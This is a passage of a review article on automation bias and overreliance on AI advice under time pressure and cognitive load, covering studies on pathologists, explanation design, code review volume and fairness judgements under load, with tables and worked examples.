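In Shaw and Nave's favour, people followed the chatbot much more closely than they usually follow advice. In a 2009 study by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, people moved only about 30 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. But Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to ask, presumably when they wanted help. They also had to accept or reject the chatbot's answer outright, because people can't move part of the way towards the answer to a puzzle as they can with an estimate.

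Shaw and Nave expected the third study to help settle the matter, because feedback should weaken deference that depends on how accurate the AI seems. Feedback and pay together did weaken it considerably, as ordinary advice-taking would predict, but many people still followed wrong answers. The method may be their most useful contribution. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw pointed out that showing people an AI's answer is different from letting them decide whether and how to ask for one. That decision matters under a deadline because asking takes time.

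### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people with training in pathology to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants estimated the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of the images. In both sessions, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

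| | Average error without AI | Average error with AI | Weight on the AI's estimate | Right judgements lost to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 13.6 points | 11.7 points | 0.49 | 19 of 280 |
| 10 seconds | 15.3 points | 12.2 points | 0.55 | 19 of 280 |

For the last column, Rosbach and colleagues used a threshold of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test requires. They counted cases in which an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. The deadline made no difference to how often this happened, but with only 19 cases in each condition, they could have missed a moderate effect. The rate of about 7 per cent looks low partly because they divided by all the estimates, including those where the AI was right.

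The weight in the table measures how far the experts moved towards the AI:

weight = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Suppose an expert's initial estimate is 40 per cent and the AI's is 20 per cent. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.49, her final estimate is about 30 per cent. At a weight of 0.55, it is 29 per cent. The increase in weight was statistically significant, but in this example the deadline changes her final estimate by only about one percentage point.

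Even that small increase may not all reflect reliance on the AI. The formula ignores direction, so an expert who moves from 40 to 50 per cent, away from the AI's 20, still gets a weight of 0.25. People also rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart, and hurried estimates probably vary more, which alone could raise the weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data with a model that estimates separate weights for the expert's own estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was again higher under the deadline, which they interpret as stronger anchoring, though the experts' own estimates still had slightly more weight than the AI's. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

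Rosbach and colleagues also concluded that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. When the experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, their average error was 27.8 points with a deadline and 19.4 without. Errors varied so widely within these two groups of 19 that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Across both conditions, following the AI turned 38 right judgements into wrong ones and only 29 wrong judgements into right ones, even though it reduced the average error. An AI can bring estimates closer to the truth on average and still push some of them to the wrong side of a threshold that affects treatment. However, the experts had no second round without AI, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

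Earlier research on deadlines was just as mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Stephen Rice and colleagues in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a later one by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which people relied on it less.

### A timer that changed nothing

*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a bachelor's thesis from Radboud University, found no detectable effect of a time limit on advice-taking. The 71 participants, mostly psychology students, played a game in which they could trust another player with money or stay out. They saw the other player's last three moves and a recommendation labelled as coming from ChatGPT or another participant. They played first without a timer and then with one.

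The timer's estimated effect on whether participants followed the advice was almost exactly zero (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.77 to 1.24, p = .999). Participants followed about 42 per cent of the advice, so the interval is compatible with a change of roughly five or six percentage points in either direction. This is reasonably good evidence against a large effect in this game.

But participants may have relied on the advice too little for the timer to make much difference. Someone choosing at random between the two options would match the advice half the time, and these participants matched it less often than that. They also had two seconds with the other player's record before the advice appeared, and two more before they could answer, which may be plenty of time for such a simple choice. Everyone played the timed rounds last, so practice could have offset the time pressure. The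 thesis also did not measure how often people followed bad advice.

Yang and colleagues, in contrast, found that time pressure made students rely more on an algorithm when estimating weights. Estimating a weight is harder than reading three moves, so a hurried person has more reason to want help. The hurried students may have been right to rely more on the algorithm if their own estimates had become worse.

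### Which answer comes first

When someone starts from one answer and adjusts it as she thinks, a deadline stops her partway. A simple formula shows why it matters where she starts:

estimate after t seconds = considered estimate + (starting estimate − considered estimate) × ½^(t/20)

Suppose a loan officer would put an applicant's risk of default at 24 per cent if she had unlimited time. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that every 20 seconds of thought halves the distance between her current estimate and that figure. If she starts from the AI's estimate of 8 per cent, she reaches 16 per cent after 20 seconds and 22 per cent after a minute. If she starts from her own first guess of 30 per cent, she reaches 27 per cent after 20 seconds. A 20-second deadline therefore leaves her too close to her starting point, whether that was the AI's estimate or her own guess.

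*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, applied the idea of anchoring to AI advice. In their first experiment, giving people more time helped them move away from the AI's answer. Because time is limited, they then designed a method that gave people more time for the decisions on which the AI was least confident. In a second experiment, this improved decisions when the AI was unsure and wrong, provided that people also got an explanation. The method wouldn't help with the AI's confident mistakes, because people would have the least time for those.

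In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with the AI's advice either on the screen from the start or available only after a first answer. When people answered first, overreliance rose marginally under time pressure. This is some evidence that people in a hurry don't simply keep whichever answer came first, because overreliance should then have fallen. Showing the advice from the start saved significantly more time under pressure. People who had been under pressure performed much the same after it ended, so experiments that always put the timed part first may underestimate its effect.

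Swaroop and colleagues found that the best arrangement depended on the person. How often people overrelied on the AI was a key predictor of how they used each type of assistance. An average over everyone could therefore hide the effect of a deadline, for example if the deadline makes people who already copy the AI copy it more but makes others rely more on their own answers.

The effect may also depend on which part of the decision is rushed. Shiye Cao, Catalina Gomez and Chien-Ming Huang studied this in 2023 by applying time pressure to different phases of AI-assisted decisions. People who have to rush their first answer have less confidence in it and more reason to accept the AI's. Someone who has time to form an answer but only five seconds to consider the recommendation can't check it, and may find it easiest to keep their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues thought the small rise in overreliance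 in their experiment probably depended on how rushed people were in each phase. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the 30 seconds had to cover everything, including typing a question to the chatbot, so their result can't show what would happen if people had time to think first and only the checking was rushed.

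## When the AI's own explanations and output are the load

An AI system can overload a loan officer even when she has no distractions or deadline. Its recommendation may come with a confidence score, a chart of twelve factors and three paragraphs of reasons, and she has to read all of it as well as the applicant's file. Designers add this material to help her judge the recommendation, but it only helps if it saves her more effort than it takes. AI can also add load by producing more work for people to check.

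### What it takes to use an explanation

Suppose the system recommends approving a loan. It explains that income added 30 points to the applicant's score, length of employment added 15 and existing debts took away 10. To catch a mistake with this explanation, the officer has to do four things:

- She reads it and works out what the points mean.
- She keeps it in mind while she opens the file.
- She compares it with the case, for example by checking that the bank statements show the income the system used.
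- She decides whether any problem she finds makes the recommendation wrong. An income figure can be slightly out of date without changing the decision, and every figure can be right even though the system has left out something important.

A longer list of factors makes all four steps harder. Most people can't hold eight factors in mind, so she has to keep going back to the explanation. Some mistakes show up only when she compares two facts, such as two full-time jobs with overlapping hours, and eight facts make 28 pairs to compare. Extra text takes longer to read and spreads out the figures she needs. Conflicting cues, such as strong reasons next to a confidence score of 55 per cent, mostly affect the last step, because she has to decide which to believe.

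A check fails if any step fails, so small difficulties add up. If a reviewer completes each of four steps properly 90 per cent of the time, and the steps don't affect one another, she completes all four properly 66 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, that falls to 41 per cent.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

The best-known experiments on this problem used models far simpler than today's AI systems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula.

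In the first experiment, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Four groups also saw a model's predicted price, and a fifth group had no model. The predicted price was the same across the four groups for nearly every apartment. Two of the four saw the formula behind the price, while the other two saw only the price. Within each pair, one group's model used two of the facts and the other's used all eight. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount.

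Participants practised on ten apartments with feedback, then priced twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the formula of a model that used two facts about each apartment were best at guessing the model's prediction. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people whose model used eight facts and had its formula hidden. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model.

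The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a large mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had made this apartment up, so it had no true price, but the model's price was clearly unreasonably high. People with any model gave higher estimates than people without one, and those who could see the formula stayed closest to the model's price. With the other, less extreme apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no significant difference in how far people moved away from the model's price.

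Three more experiments tested how well this result held up:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = .003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes (p < .001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they heard about the model | No clear difference (p = .85) |
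| 4, without a warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's prediction | Yes (p < .001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No clear difference (p = .996) |

### Did the formula overload people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The warning in the fourth experiment told people that the apartment had an unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. It improved estimates overall and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Pricing the apartments first may have helped in the same way, because people looked at the rooms before they saw the formula.

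The first two experiments provide some further support, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at predicting the model's price, and their own estimates were the furthest from that price and the least accurate.

But they never measured load, and overload can't easily explain one of their results. If too much information hides mistakes, people should miss more of them with an eight-fact formula than with a two-fact one. However, the number of facts had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's large mistakes, which is why the fourth experiment used only two-fact models. Most people can easily keep two prices in mind, one per bathroom and one per square foot.

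The formula may instead have directed people's attention to the facts it used. Someone who sees that bathrooms are worth $350,000 each may count the bathrooms and never think about the bedrooms. Or she may notice the odd layout but assume that a price with such clear arithmetic must be about right. The warning would help in either case, so its success doesn't show that people were overloaded.

The warning's effect is also less certain for the fourth experiment's other unusual apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Seeing the formula made a difference of 3.51 standard errors without the warning and 1.64 with it. If both estimates were about equally precise, the gap between them is only about 1.3 times its own standard error, which could easily be due to chance. The same calculation gives about 2.6 for the apartment in the table, which is much stronger evidence that the warning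 had an effect.

Researchers could test the overload explanation directly by having some people remember digits while they use a visible or hidden formula. If seeing the formula takes up working memory, remembering digits should increase the visible formula's disadvantage. If seeing it only draws attention to the wrong facts, the digits might make little difference.

### Measuring the load of a chart

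Designers could limit the load of an explanation more easily if they could estimate it before anyone used the system. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate it for charts of generalised additive models, which predict an outcome by adding up a separate effect for each factor. Each effect gets its own line chart, which might show how a house's predicted price changes with the number of rooms. One chart is fairly easy to read, but a model with twelve factors needs twelve.

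People tend to read a curve in sections that end where it changes direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. When a factor has a straight-line effect, designers can replace its line chart with a single bar in a shared bar chart. Abdul and colleagues estimated the total load as

load = sections of curves + α × straight-line charts + β × bars

To find the weights, they timed 305 people memorizing different sets of charts. Their results imply that a straight-line chart adds about 1.8 times as much load as one section of a curve, and that a bar adds about 1.2 times as much as one section. (The paper gives β as 0.686, but this seems to compare a bar with a straight-line chart.) Each section of a curve may add so little because people apparently take in several sections together.

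Suppose a loan model has ten factors, each with a three-section curve, giving a load of 30. If the designers keep two curves and turn the other eight into bars, the load falls to 6 + 8 × 1.2, or about 16. These figures are only a rough guide to how long a particular person will take to read the charts, because the analysis explained only about a third of the variation in reading times, even with age and memory for the charts included. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) also treat the number of turning points as a possible source of complexity in these charts.

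Abdul and colleagues then showed 398 people one of three explanations of house prices, which used only bars, only curves or a mixture. People read the bars and the mixture faster than the curves and remembered them more accurately. But when they had to calculate how much the price would change if one factor changed, they did best with curves and worst with bars. They could see the charts while they answered, so this wasn't a memory problem. Some complained that the bars left them with a lot of arithmetic.

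A loan officer could face the same trade-off. A chart with a few bars is quick to read, but it may not show whether the system would still have approved the loan if the applicant earned £200 less a month. She would need that information to check the decision if she found that the system had overstated his income.

The study didn't include any wrong advice, so it can't show which charts help people catch mistakes. Participants also rated their mental effort about equally high for all three explanations, even though reading times differed. Nearly four in five of the people who attempted the study failed its screening test, so those who took part were unusually good at reading charts. Many bank customers, and perhaps some loan officers, would find all three explanations harder than they did.

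### When a short explanation makes wrong advice convincing

An explanation that is easy to read might still lead people to accept wrong advice by making the system look competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, June 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone received advice from an AI model, and 102 also saw how the car's features had influenced the advice. The researchers kept these explanations short to avoid overloading people. The model was 98 per cent accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time.

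Matschak and colleagues expected explanations to have two opposite effects. An explanation could make people think again by showing that the AI had used different evidence from theirs. It could also make them trust the AI's competence more and see the AI, rather than themselves, as responsible for the answer.

Their results fit this account. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both attitudes were linked to giving up more right answers for the AI's wrong advice. Among people with similar trust and views about responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers, but this link was weaker overall than the harmful ones through trust and responsibility.

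However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They asked about transparency, trust and responsibility after all twelve cars, so people who had often followed the AI may have said they trusted it because they had followed it. The direct comparison between the groups is much less clear. The published correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers is 0.105, which implies that people gave up about 1.14 right answers each with explanations and about 0.85 without them. With 200 people, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ .14).

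The part of the effect that occurs through transparency is even smaller. Multiplying the published estimates for each link gives about 0.09 extra wrong answers per person, or one for every eleven people who saw explanations. The experiment therefore supports a possible way that explanations do harm, but it doesn't establish that they increased overreliance.

If they did, overload probably wasn't the reason, because the explanations were short. Removing more detail might then make no difference, or make things worse if it left people with a reassuring summary and nothing to check. But Matschak and colleagues didn't measure the load of the explanations, so they couldn't tell whether people who found the explanations demanding were more easily convinced. Participants did find the task itself hard, rating its difficulty at 5.78 out of 7.

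### Full and selective explanations

People affected by a decision may also have to choose between an explanation that is easy to read and one that tells them enough. Some researchers recommend selective explanations, which give only the main causes, and contrastive ones, which say why one outcome happened instead of another. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people actually prefer these. They collected their data in 2022 from 698 people, each of whom imagined receiving one decision, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or a film recommendation. Participants then ranked six explanations of it. A refused loan applicant might read versions like these:

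| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | A list of every factor behind the refusal |
| Counterfactual | "You would have got the loan if you had a job and earned over £30,000." |
| Contrast with someone else | "An applicant who got the loan had a job, and you don't." |
| Contrast with the past | "You got a loan last year, when you had a job." |
| Brief similar case | "Another applicant without a job was also refused." |
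| Full similar case | Another refused applicant, compared on every factor |

People found it harder to separate important from unimportant information in complete explanations than in most other types. Yet they ranked them highest for understanding the decision, and also for trust, usefulness and overall preference. In the loan scenario, however, people most often preferred the counterfactual or the contrast with a successful applicant, perhaps because these suggested what they could change.

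So an explanation that is harder to sort through can still leave people feeling better informed. But everyone read all six explanations, so they could easily see what the shorter ones left out. An applicant who receives only the counterfactual may not realise that his credit history also counted against him. Reading six explanations together is also harder than reading one, and rankings don't measure how much more demanding the complete version was.

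Ahn and colleagues measured what people liked but did not test whether they could spot a bad decision. In written comments, 135 participants said they liked or disliked explanations because of particular factors. Many liked explanations that named a factor they already thought important, which for a loan was often income or employment. Looking for such a factor can be a reasonable check, since a system that ignored income would be suspect, but an explanation can name income even when the system has the wrong figure for it. An explanation may also make a decision seem fairer without making it easier to check.

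### When explanations make checking easier

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance on the AI in the largest mazes, but written directions did not. The highlighted route was drawn on the maze itself, so people did not have to remember anything.

People may also benefit when an explanation reveals that the AI has left out something they know. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 23 healthcare professionals decided whether to admit ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A real decision tool recommended admitting patients or sending them home, but considered only how severe their COVID-19 was. For the first five patients, the professionals saw the tool's recommendation and a risk score. For the other five,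 they also saw which factors had influenced the score and how earlier patients with similar scores had fared, including some whom the tool had misjudged.

In each half, the tool wrongly recommended sending home one patient who needed hospital care because of cancer or its treatment. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias and helped with ambiguous cases. A professional who knew that a patient had just had chemotherapy could see that the tool's factors didn't include the treatment. But the explanations made some participants work harder, and some showed confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed. The professionals' ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly.

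This is weak evidence that explanations helped, because they always came in the second half, when people had more practice. Each half also had only one wrong recommendation, and the one in the second half may have been easier to recognise.

The maze route and the list of medical factors were useful because people could compare them with something they could see or already knew. Many explanations don't allow that comparison. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, points out that explainable AI is in practice designed more for developers than for users. A developer may want to know how much weight a model gives to income, while a loan officer needs to know whether the model has the right income for this applicant. If the explanation showed the income figure next to the bank statement line it came from, the officer could check it without relying on memory or searching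 the file.

### When there is more output to check

A chatbot that drafts reports or writes code saves work, but someone still has to check its output. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information) about how they used generative AI. They described a shift in effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more.

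The survey relied on what respondents remembered and were willing to say. To report that AI saved them effort, they had to imagine doing the same work without it, and Yu and colleagues found that people overestimate how hard simple tasks are to do alone. Respondents also couldn't report mistakes they had never noticed. Spending more effort on verification doesn't mean doing it well, since many medical students in the prescribing experiment looked up a medicine and still followed a false warning about it.

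The link between confidence in AI and critical thinking could also have more than one explanation. People may think less critically because they trust the AI, or they may trust it more because they use it for easy tasks that need little thought.

Software teams keep records that don't depend on anyone's memory. A developer proposes a change to a shared program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues can review before they merge the change. They can revert it later if it causes problems. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests per active developer had roughly doubled, while merge and revert rates stayed flat.

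This may mean that reviewers were coping with the extra work. But the same rates could also hide much weaker review, as these invented figures show:

| | Pull requests | With a serious mistake | Caught in review | Merged | Mistakes merged | Reverted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 920 (92%) | 20 | 16 (1.7% of merged) |
| After, review as good as before | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 1,840 (92%) | 40 | 32 (1.7% of merged) |
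| After, weaker review | 2,000 | 320 | 160 | 1,840 (92%) | 160 | 32 (1.7% of merged) |

In the last row, reviewers catch half the mistakes instead of 80 per cent. The merge rate stays the same because more pull requests contain mistakes. The revert rate stays the same because the team reverts a fifth of the mistakes it merges, down from four fifths. That could happen if busy developers notice fewer problems, if the problems take longer to appear, or if people fix them with a new change instead of a revert.

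Flat rates don't show that review got worse, either. Developers may now submit smaller changes that are easier to review, and reviewers may have better tools for finding mistakes. To find out whether review got worse, researchers would need to plant known mistakes and count how many of them reviewers catch, or trace later faults back to the changes that caused them.

If the number of changes doubles and the rates of making and catching mistakes stay the same, twice as many mistakes get through. If reviewers catch a smaller share than before, the cause may be lack of time rather than cognitive load. With the same hours for twice as many changes, they can spend only half as long on each, so they may miss mistakes even when every change is easy to understand.

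## How people judge fairness when attention is short

People affected by a decision mostly want to know whether it was fair, which is a different task from weighing advice. Suppose a company pays a student a £500 bonus at the end of a summer job. She knows at once whether she is pleased. To judge whether the bonus is fair, she also has to know what the other students got, what rule the company used, and whether it applied the rule to everyone. If the rule was a fixed amount per hour and there were ten students, she would have to divide each of the ten bonuses by the hours that student worked. The company probably doesn't share most of these figures.

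Psychologists and economists have studied such judgements with bonuses, rents and imaginary treasure, without any AI.

### Filling in missing facts

Fairness heuristic theory, which E. Allan Lind, Kees van den Bos and others developed in the 1990s, describes how people judge fairness without all the facts. Anyone who accepts an authority's decisions risks being exploited, so people want to know early whether they can trust the authority. They rarely have direct evidence, so they form a quick impression of its fairness from whatever they learn first or most easily. They then use that impression to interpret later events and fill in what they don't know, and they revise it only if something surprises them.

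In 1997, van den Bos, Lind and colleagues tested how people judge their own outcome when they don't know what others received. Participants received an outcome after a fairer or less fair procedure, for example with or without a chance to give their opinion first. Those who didn't know another person's outcome were more content with their own when the procedure was fairer. The procedure made less difference to people who knew the other person's outcome, because they could compare the two outcomes directly.

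The substitution also works in reverse. In a 1999 study, van den Bos found that people who knew nothing about the procedure judged it by their outcome. Another of his 1997 studies found that the procedure and the outcome each influenced people more when they learned about it first.

These experiments withheld information from people but didn't load their working memory. A busy student who has her colleagues' figures but no time to compare them may act like someone who never saw them, though the experiments didn't test this.

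### More content with being overpaid

Van den Bos, Peters and colleagues (2006), in *On preferences and doing the right thing*, tested how load affects people who receive more than an equally deserving person. In their first experiment, 138 students imagined getting a 500-guilder bonus for a summer job, while a fellow student who had worked just as well got 250, 500 or 750. Half the students had to remember eight symbols while they answered, and the other half only one.

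In the second experiment, 154 students imagined paying 750 guilders in rent while a neighbour in a comparable house paid less, the same or more. Half had to answer as quickly as possible, so the experiment used time pressure rather than a second task. In the third, 168 students did a quiz and received three bonuses. They heard that another participant had done equally well and received one, three or five bonuses.

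The table shows average satisfaction on a seven-point scale, first without and then with the extra load or time pressure.

| Experiment | Same as the other person | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, remembering symbols | 6.5 → 6.3 | 3.0 → 4.0 | 1.6 → 2.0 |
| 2, answering quickly | 4.7 → 4.1 | 3.8 → 4.7 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| 3, remembering symbols | 5.3 → 5.0 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.9 → 3.7 |

The changes were statistically significant only among people who were better off. Van den Bos and colleagues explain these changes with David Messick and Keith Sentis's idea that people usually know what they would like before they know what is fair. Someone who gets more than a colleague is pleased at first, then notices that the arrangement is unfair and becomes less pleased. This correction takes working memory, much as correcting a fast answer does in dual-process theories, so people under load stay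 more pleased. For someone who gets less than a colleague, both reactions are negative, so skipping the second makes less difference.

The responses of participants who were worse off also help rule out the simpler explanation that load made people ignore what the other person got. If it had, those who were worse off should have become more satisfied too.

However, load didn't change what people considered fair. In the third experiment, students who were better off rated the fairness of the bonuses at 3.3 without load and 3.2 with it, far below the 5.6 that students with equal bonuses gave in both conditions. An additional experiment found the same pattern whether people rated fairness or satisfaction first. People under load could still tell that the division was unfair, but it bothered them less. Van den Bos and colleagues point out that a question about fairness may itself prompt people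 to think about it. The comparison was also easy, since three bonuses are more than one. A complicated rule might have been harder to judge under load, but the experiments didn't include one.

In a fourth experiment, 40 students tasted chocolate for what they thought was a marketing company. The experimenter then paid each student four euros but only two to the person beside them, who was secretly working with the researchers. Students who had to remember ten brand names rated their satisfaction at 5.5, compared with 4.8 for those who had to remember one.

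This result fits the explanation less well than it seems to. Both groups rated the fairness of their payment at 5.2, so they may not have seen much unfairness to correct for. The flyers had promised three euros, and load may instead have made people more pleased with the extra euro. Nobody in this experiment received equal pay, so it can't show whether load would also have made equally paid people happier.

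### Does self-interest come first?

Load might also make people worse at hiding their pleasure at an unfair advantage. In a 1976 study by Rivera and Tedeschi, people admitted to being happier about such an advantage when they believed a machine could detect their true feelings. Van den Bos and colleagues note that other researchers have heavily criticised that study. Participants in Van den Bos and colleagues' own research also had less reason to pretend, because they knew their answers were anonymous.

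An experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno fits less well with the idea that self-interest comes first. According to the blog post *Working to ignore our vice* (2008), participants could take the easier of two tasks and leave the other to the next person, or let a computer assign the tasks at random, and 93 per cent took the easy task. They then rated how fairly they had acted, some of them while remembering strings of seven digits. People under this load rated their own behaviour as less fair than people without it rated theirs.

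In this case, people seem to have used their spare attention to excuse themselves for choosing the unfair division. Van den Bos and colleagues' participants had only received an unfair division, so they had no choice of their own to excuse. Load did not make people rate an unfair advantage as fairer in either set of experiments.

### Dividing money while distracted

If fairness always took more effort than self-interest, people under cognitive load should also keep more money for themselves. Economists test this with the dictator game, in which one person divides money with someone who has no say in the split.

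In *Affect and fairness*, Schulz, Fischbacher and colleagues (2014) had people choose between a fair and an unfair division in a series of small dictator games. The participants did an n-back task at the same time, which kept them comparing letters in memory. People under high load chose the fair division more often, while those under low load reacted considerably more to how large their advantage would be.

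Busy people may fall back on equal division because it is a simple rule, while people with attention to spare work out whether being unfair is worth it. Carelessness could also produce this pattern, as it could in De Marco and colleagues' experiment on trust in AI. People who choose at random ignore the size of the advantage and pick the fair division half the time, which may be more often than they otherwise would.

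Hauge, Brekke and colleagues (2016), in *Keeping others in our mind or in our heart*, found no significant effect of cognitive load in three experiments. In the first, 57 students divided money between themselves and the Red Cross while remembering an easy or a difficult seven-digit number. Those with the easy number gave away 30 per cent and those with the difficult one 28 per cent. Almost everyone recalled their number, so the difficult one may not have been difficult enough.

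The other two experiments used harder strings of letters and digits, and the money went to another participant. In one, 61 people gave 45 per cent under low load and 41 per cent under high load. In the other, 74 people divided real banknotes and gave 29 and 30 per cent. Whether the money started in their own envelope or the other person's made no clear difference. People under high load said their decisions were more impulsive and less guided by thought, which suggests the memory task occupied them.

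Across all three experiments, load lowered giving by about 2 percentage points. The estimate is compatible with effects from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of about 4, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. The average can also be near zero if load affects different people in opposite ways. Hauge and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Cornelissen and colleagues in which load made people who normally care about others more generous and made more selfish people less generous.

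These games provide little evidence about how well a busy person judges someone else's decision. The person dividing the money knows the total, both shares and the rule because she chooses them herself, whereas the student with the £500 bonus has to find them out. Generosity also costs money, unlike rating fairness, so someone could recognise that an equal split is fair and still keep more than half.

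The ultimatum game is closer to judging a decision, because the recipient can reject an offer, leaving both players with nothing. Hauge and colleagues describe a study in which load had no significant effect on either player, though time pressure made recipients more likely to reject. *Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* cites experiments that tired people out before the game. Acceptance of unfair offers rose in some, fell in others and stayed the same in the rest.

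### How hard each standard of fairness is to apply

Researchers who study fair division define fairness exactly, which makes it easier to see how much work each standard takes. Suppose n people share some items, and v is the value that one of them places on a set of items. She considers the division proportional if

v(her share) ≥ v(all the items) ÷ n

and envy-free if, for every other person,

v(her share) ≥ v(that person's share)

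Under a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item, a person may prefer someone else's share as long as removing one item from it would end their envy.

Suppose four people divide a set of items, and one of them values the whole set at 100. She values her own share at 27 and the others at 35, 20 and 18. She needs only one comparison to see that her share is proportional, since 27 is more than a quarter of the total. Checking for envy can take three comparisons, one with each other share, and the division fails that test because she values one of them at 35. If that share includes an item she values at 10, the division is still envy-free up to one item for her, because without that item the share would be worth only 25. She could therefore call the same division fair or unfair depending on which standard she had the patience to apply.

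In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) had 150 people each play one of four pirates and judge divisions of ten pieces of treasure among them. Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable, and their answers depended mainly on the fraction of the total value they had received, even when they could see everyone's share. One wrote that anything over 25 per cent was satisfactory, which is the proportional standard. Several noted that a share they found acceptable wasn't necessarily fair to the other pirates. Other participants had to say whether they wanted to swap shares with another pirate, and their answers depended mainly on how much they could gain. People may therefore apply whichever standard the question brings to mind.

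Seeing everybody's share made people more likely to accept their own, and didn't measurably increase the time they took or how hard they found the task. But people who also saw how the other pirates valued the shares generally took longer or found the task harder, and they were less likely to call their own share acceptable. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that people who think harder find more reasons why a division might be unfair. People could also have seen those reasons directly in the additional figures, regardless of effort.

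Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 360 people in *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources*. They hid up to two items from one group, so that no one else's visible share looked better than the participant's own. Two other groups saw all the items, in divisions that met a stricter or a looser version of envy-freeness up to one item. People with hidden items asked to swap less than a third as often as the group with the stricter version and about a sixth as often as the group with the looser one. Even when swapping would have left them better off, they asked to swap only about a third as often as people who saw all the items. Yet they took longer to decide and rated the task as harder.

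Hosseini and colleagues conclude that people see divisions with hidden items as fairer, but people can keep a share without thinking it fair. One participant called keeping it the "safest bet", which may have been sensible for someone who couldn't tell where the missing items were. The researchers also relaxed their entry requirements for two groups, including the one with hidden items, so less experienced participants may account for some of the extra time. Neither fair-division experiment gave participants a second task, so they show how demanding it is to judge fairness but not how load affects that judgement.

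### What to expect when a decision is hard to follow

These results suggest that when a decision is hard to follow, people under load will judge it more by their own outcome and by simple cues, and less by whether the rule was fair and evenly applied. Invented fairness ratings on a seven-point scale show what that would look like:

| | Good outcome, even rule | Good outcome, uneven rule | Bad outcome, even rule | Bad outcome, uneven rule |
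|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Under load | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With full attention, the rule changes the rating by two points and the outcome changes it by one, while under load the rule changes it by one point and the outcome by two. The average rating is 4.5 in both rows, so comparing only the averages would not show this change.

Some parts of a procedure are themselves simple cues. The student with the bonus knows whether her manager asked for her opinion, but she would have to see the others' figures to know whether the company used the same hourly rate for everyone. If she is busy, she may give more weight to having had a say and less to the rate. An experiment that varied only whether people had a say could find that load makes procedures matter more, even if people had stopped checking whether the same rule applied to everyone.

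None of the experiments described here varied both load and the fairness of a procedure, so they do not test this prediction. It is most plausible when unfairness takes work to find. Van den Bos and colleagues' results suggest that busy people will still recognise unfairness as obvious as three bonuses against one.

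## How people judge the fairness of AI decisions that are hard to follow

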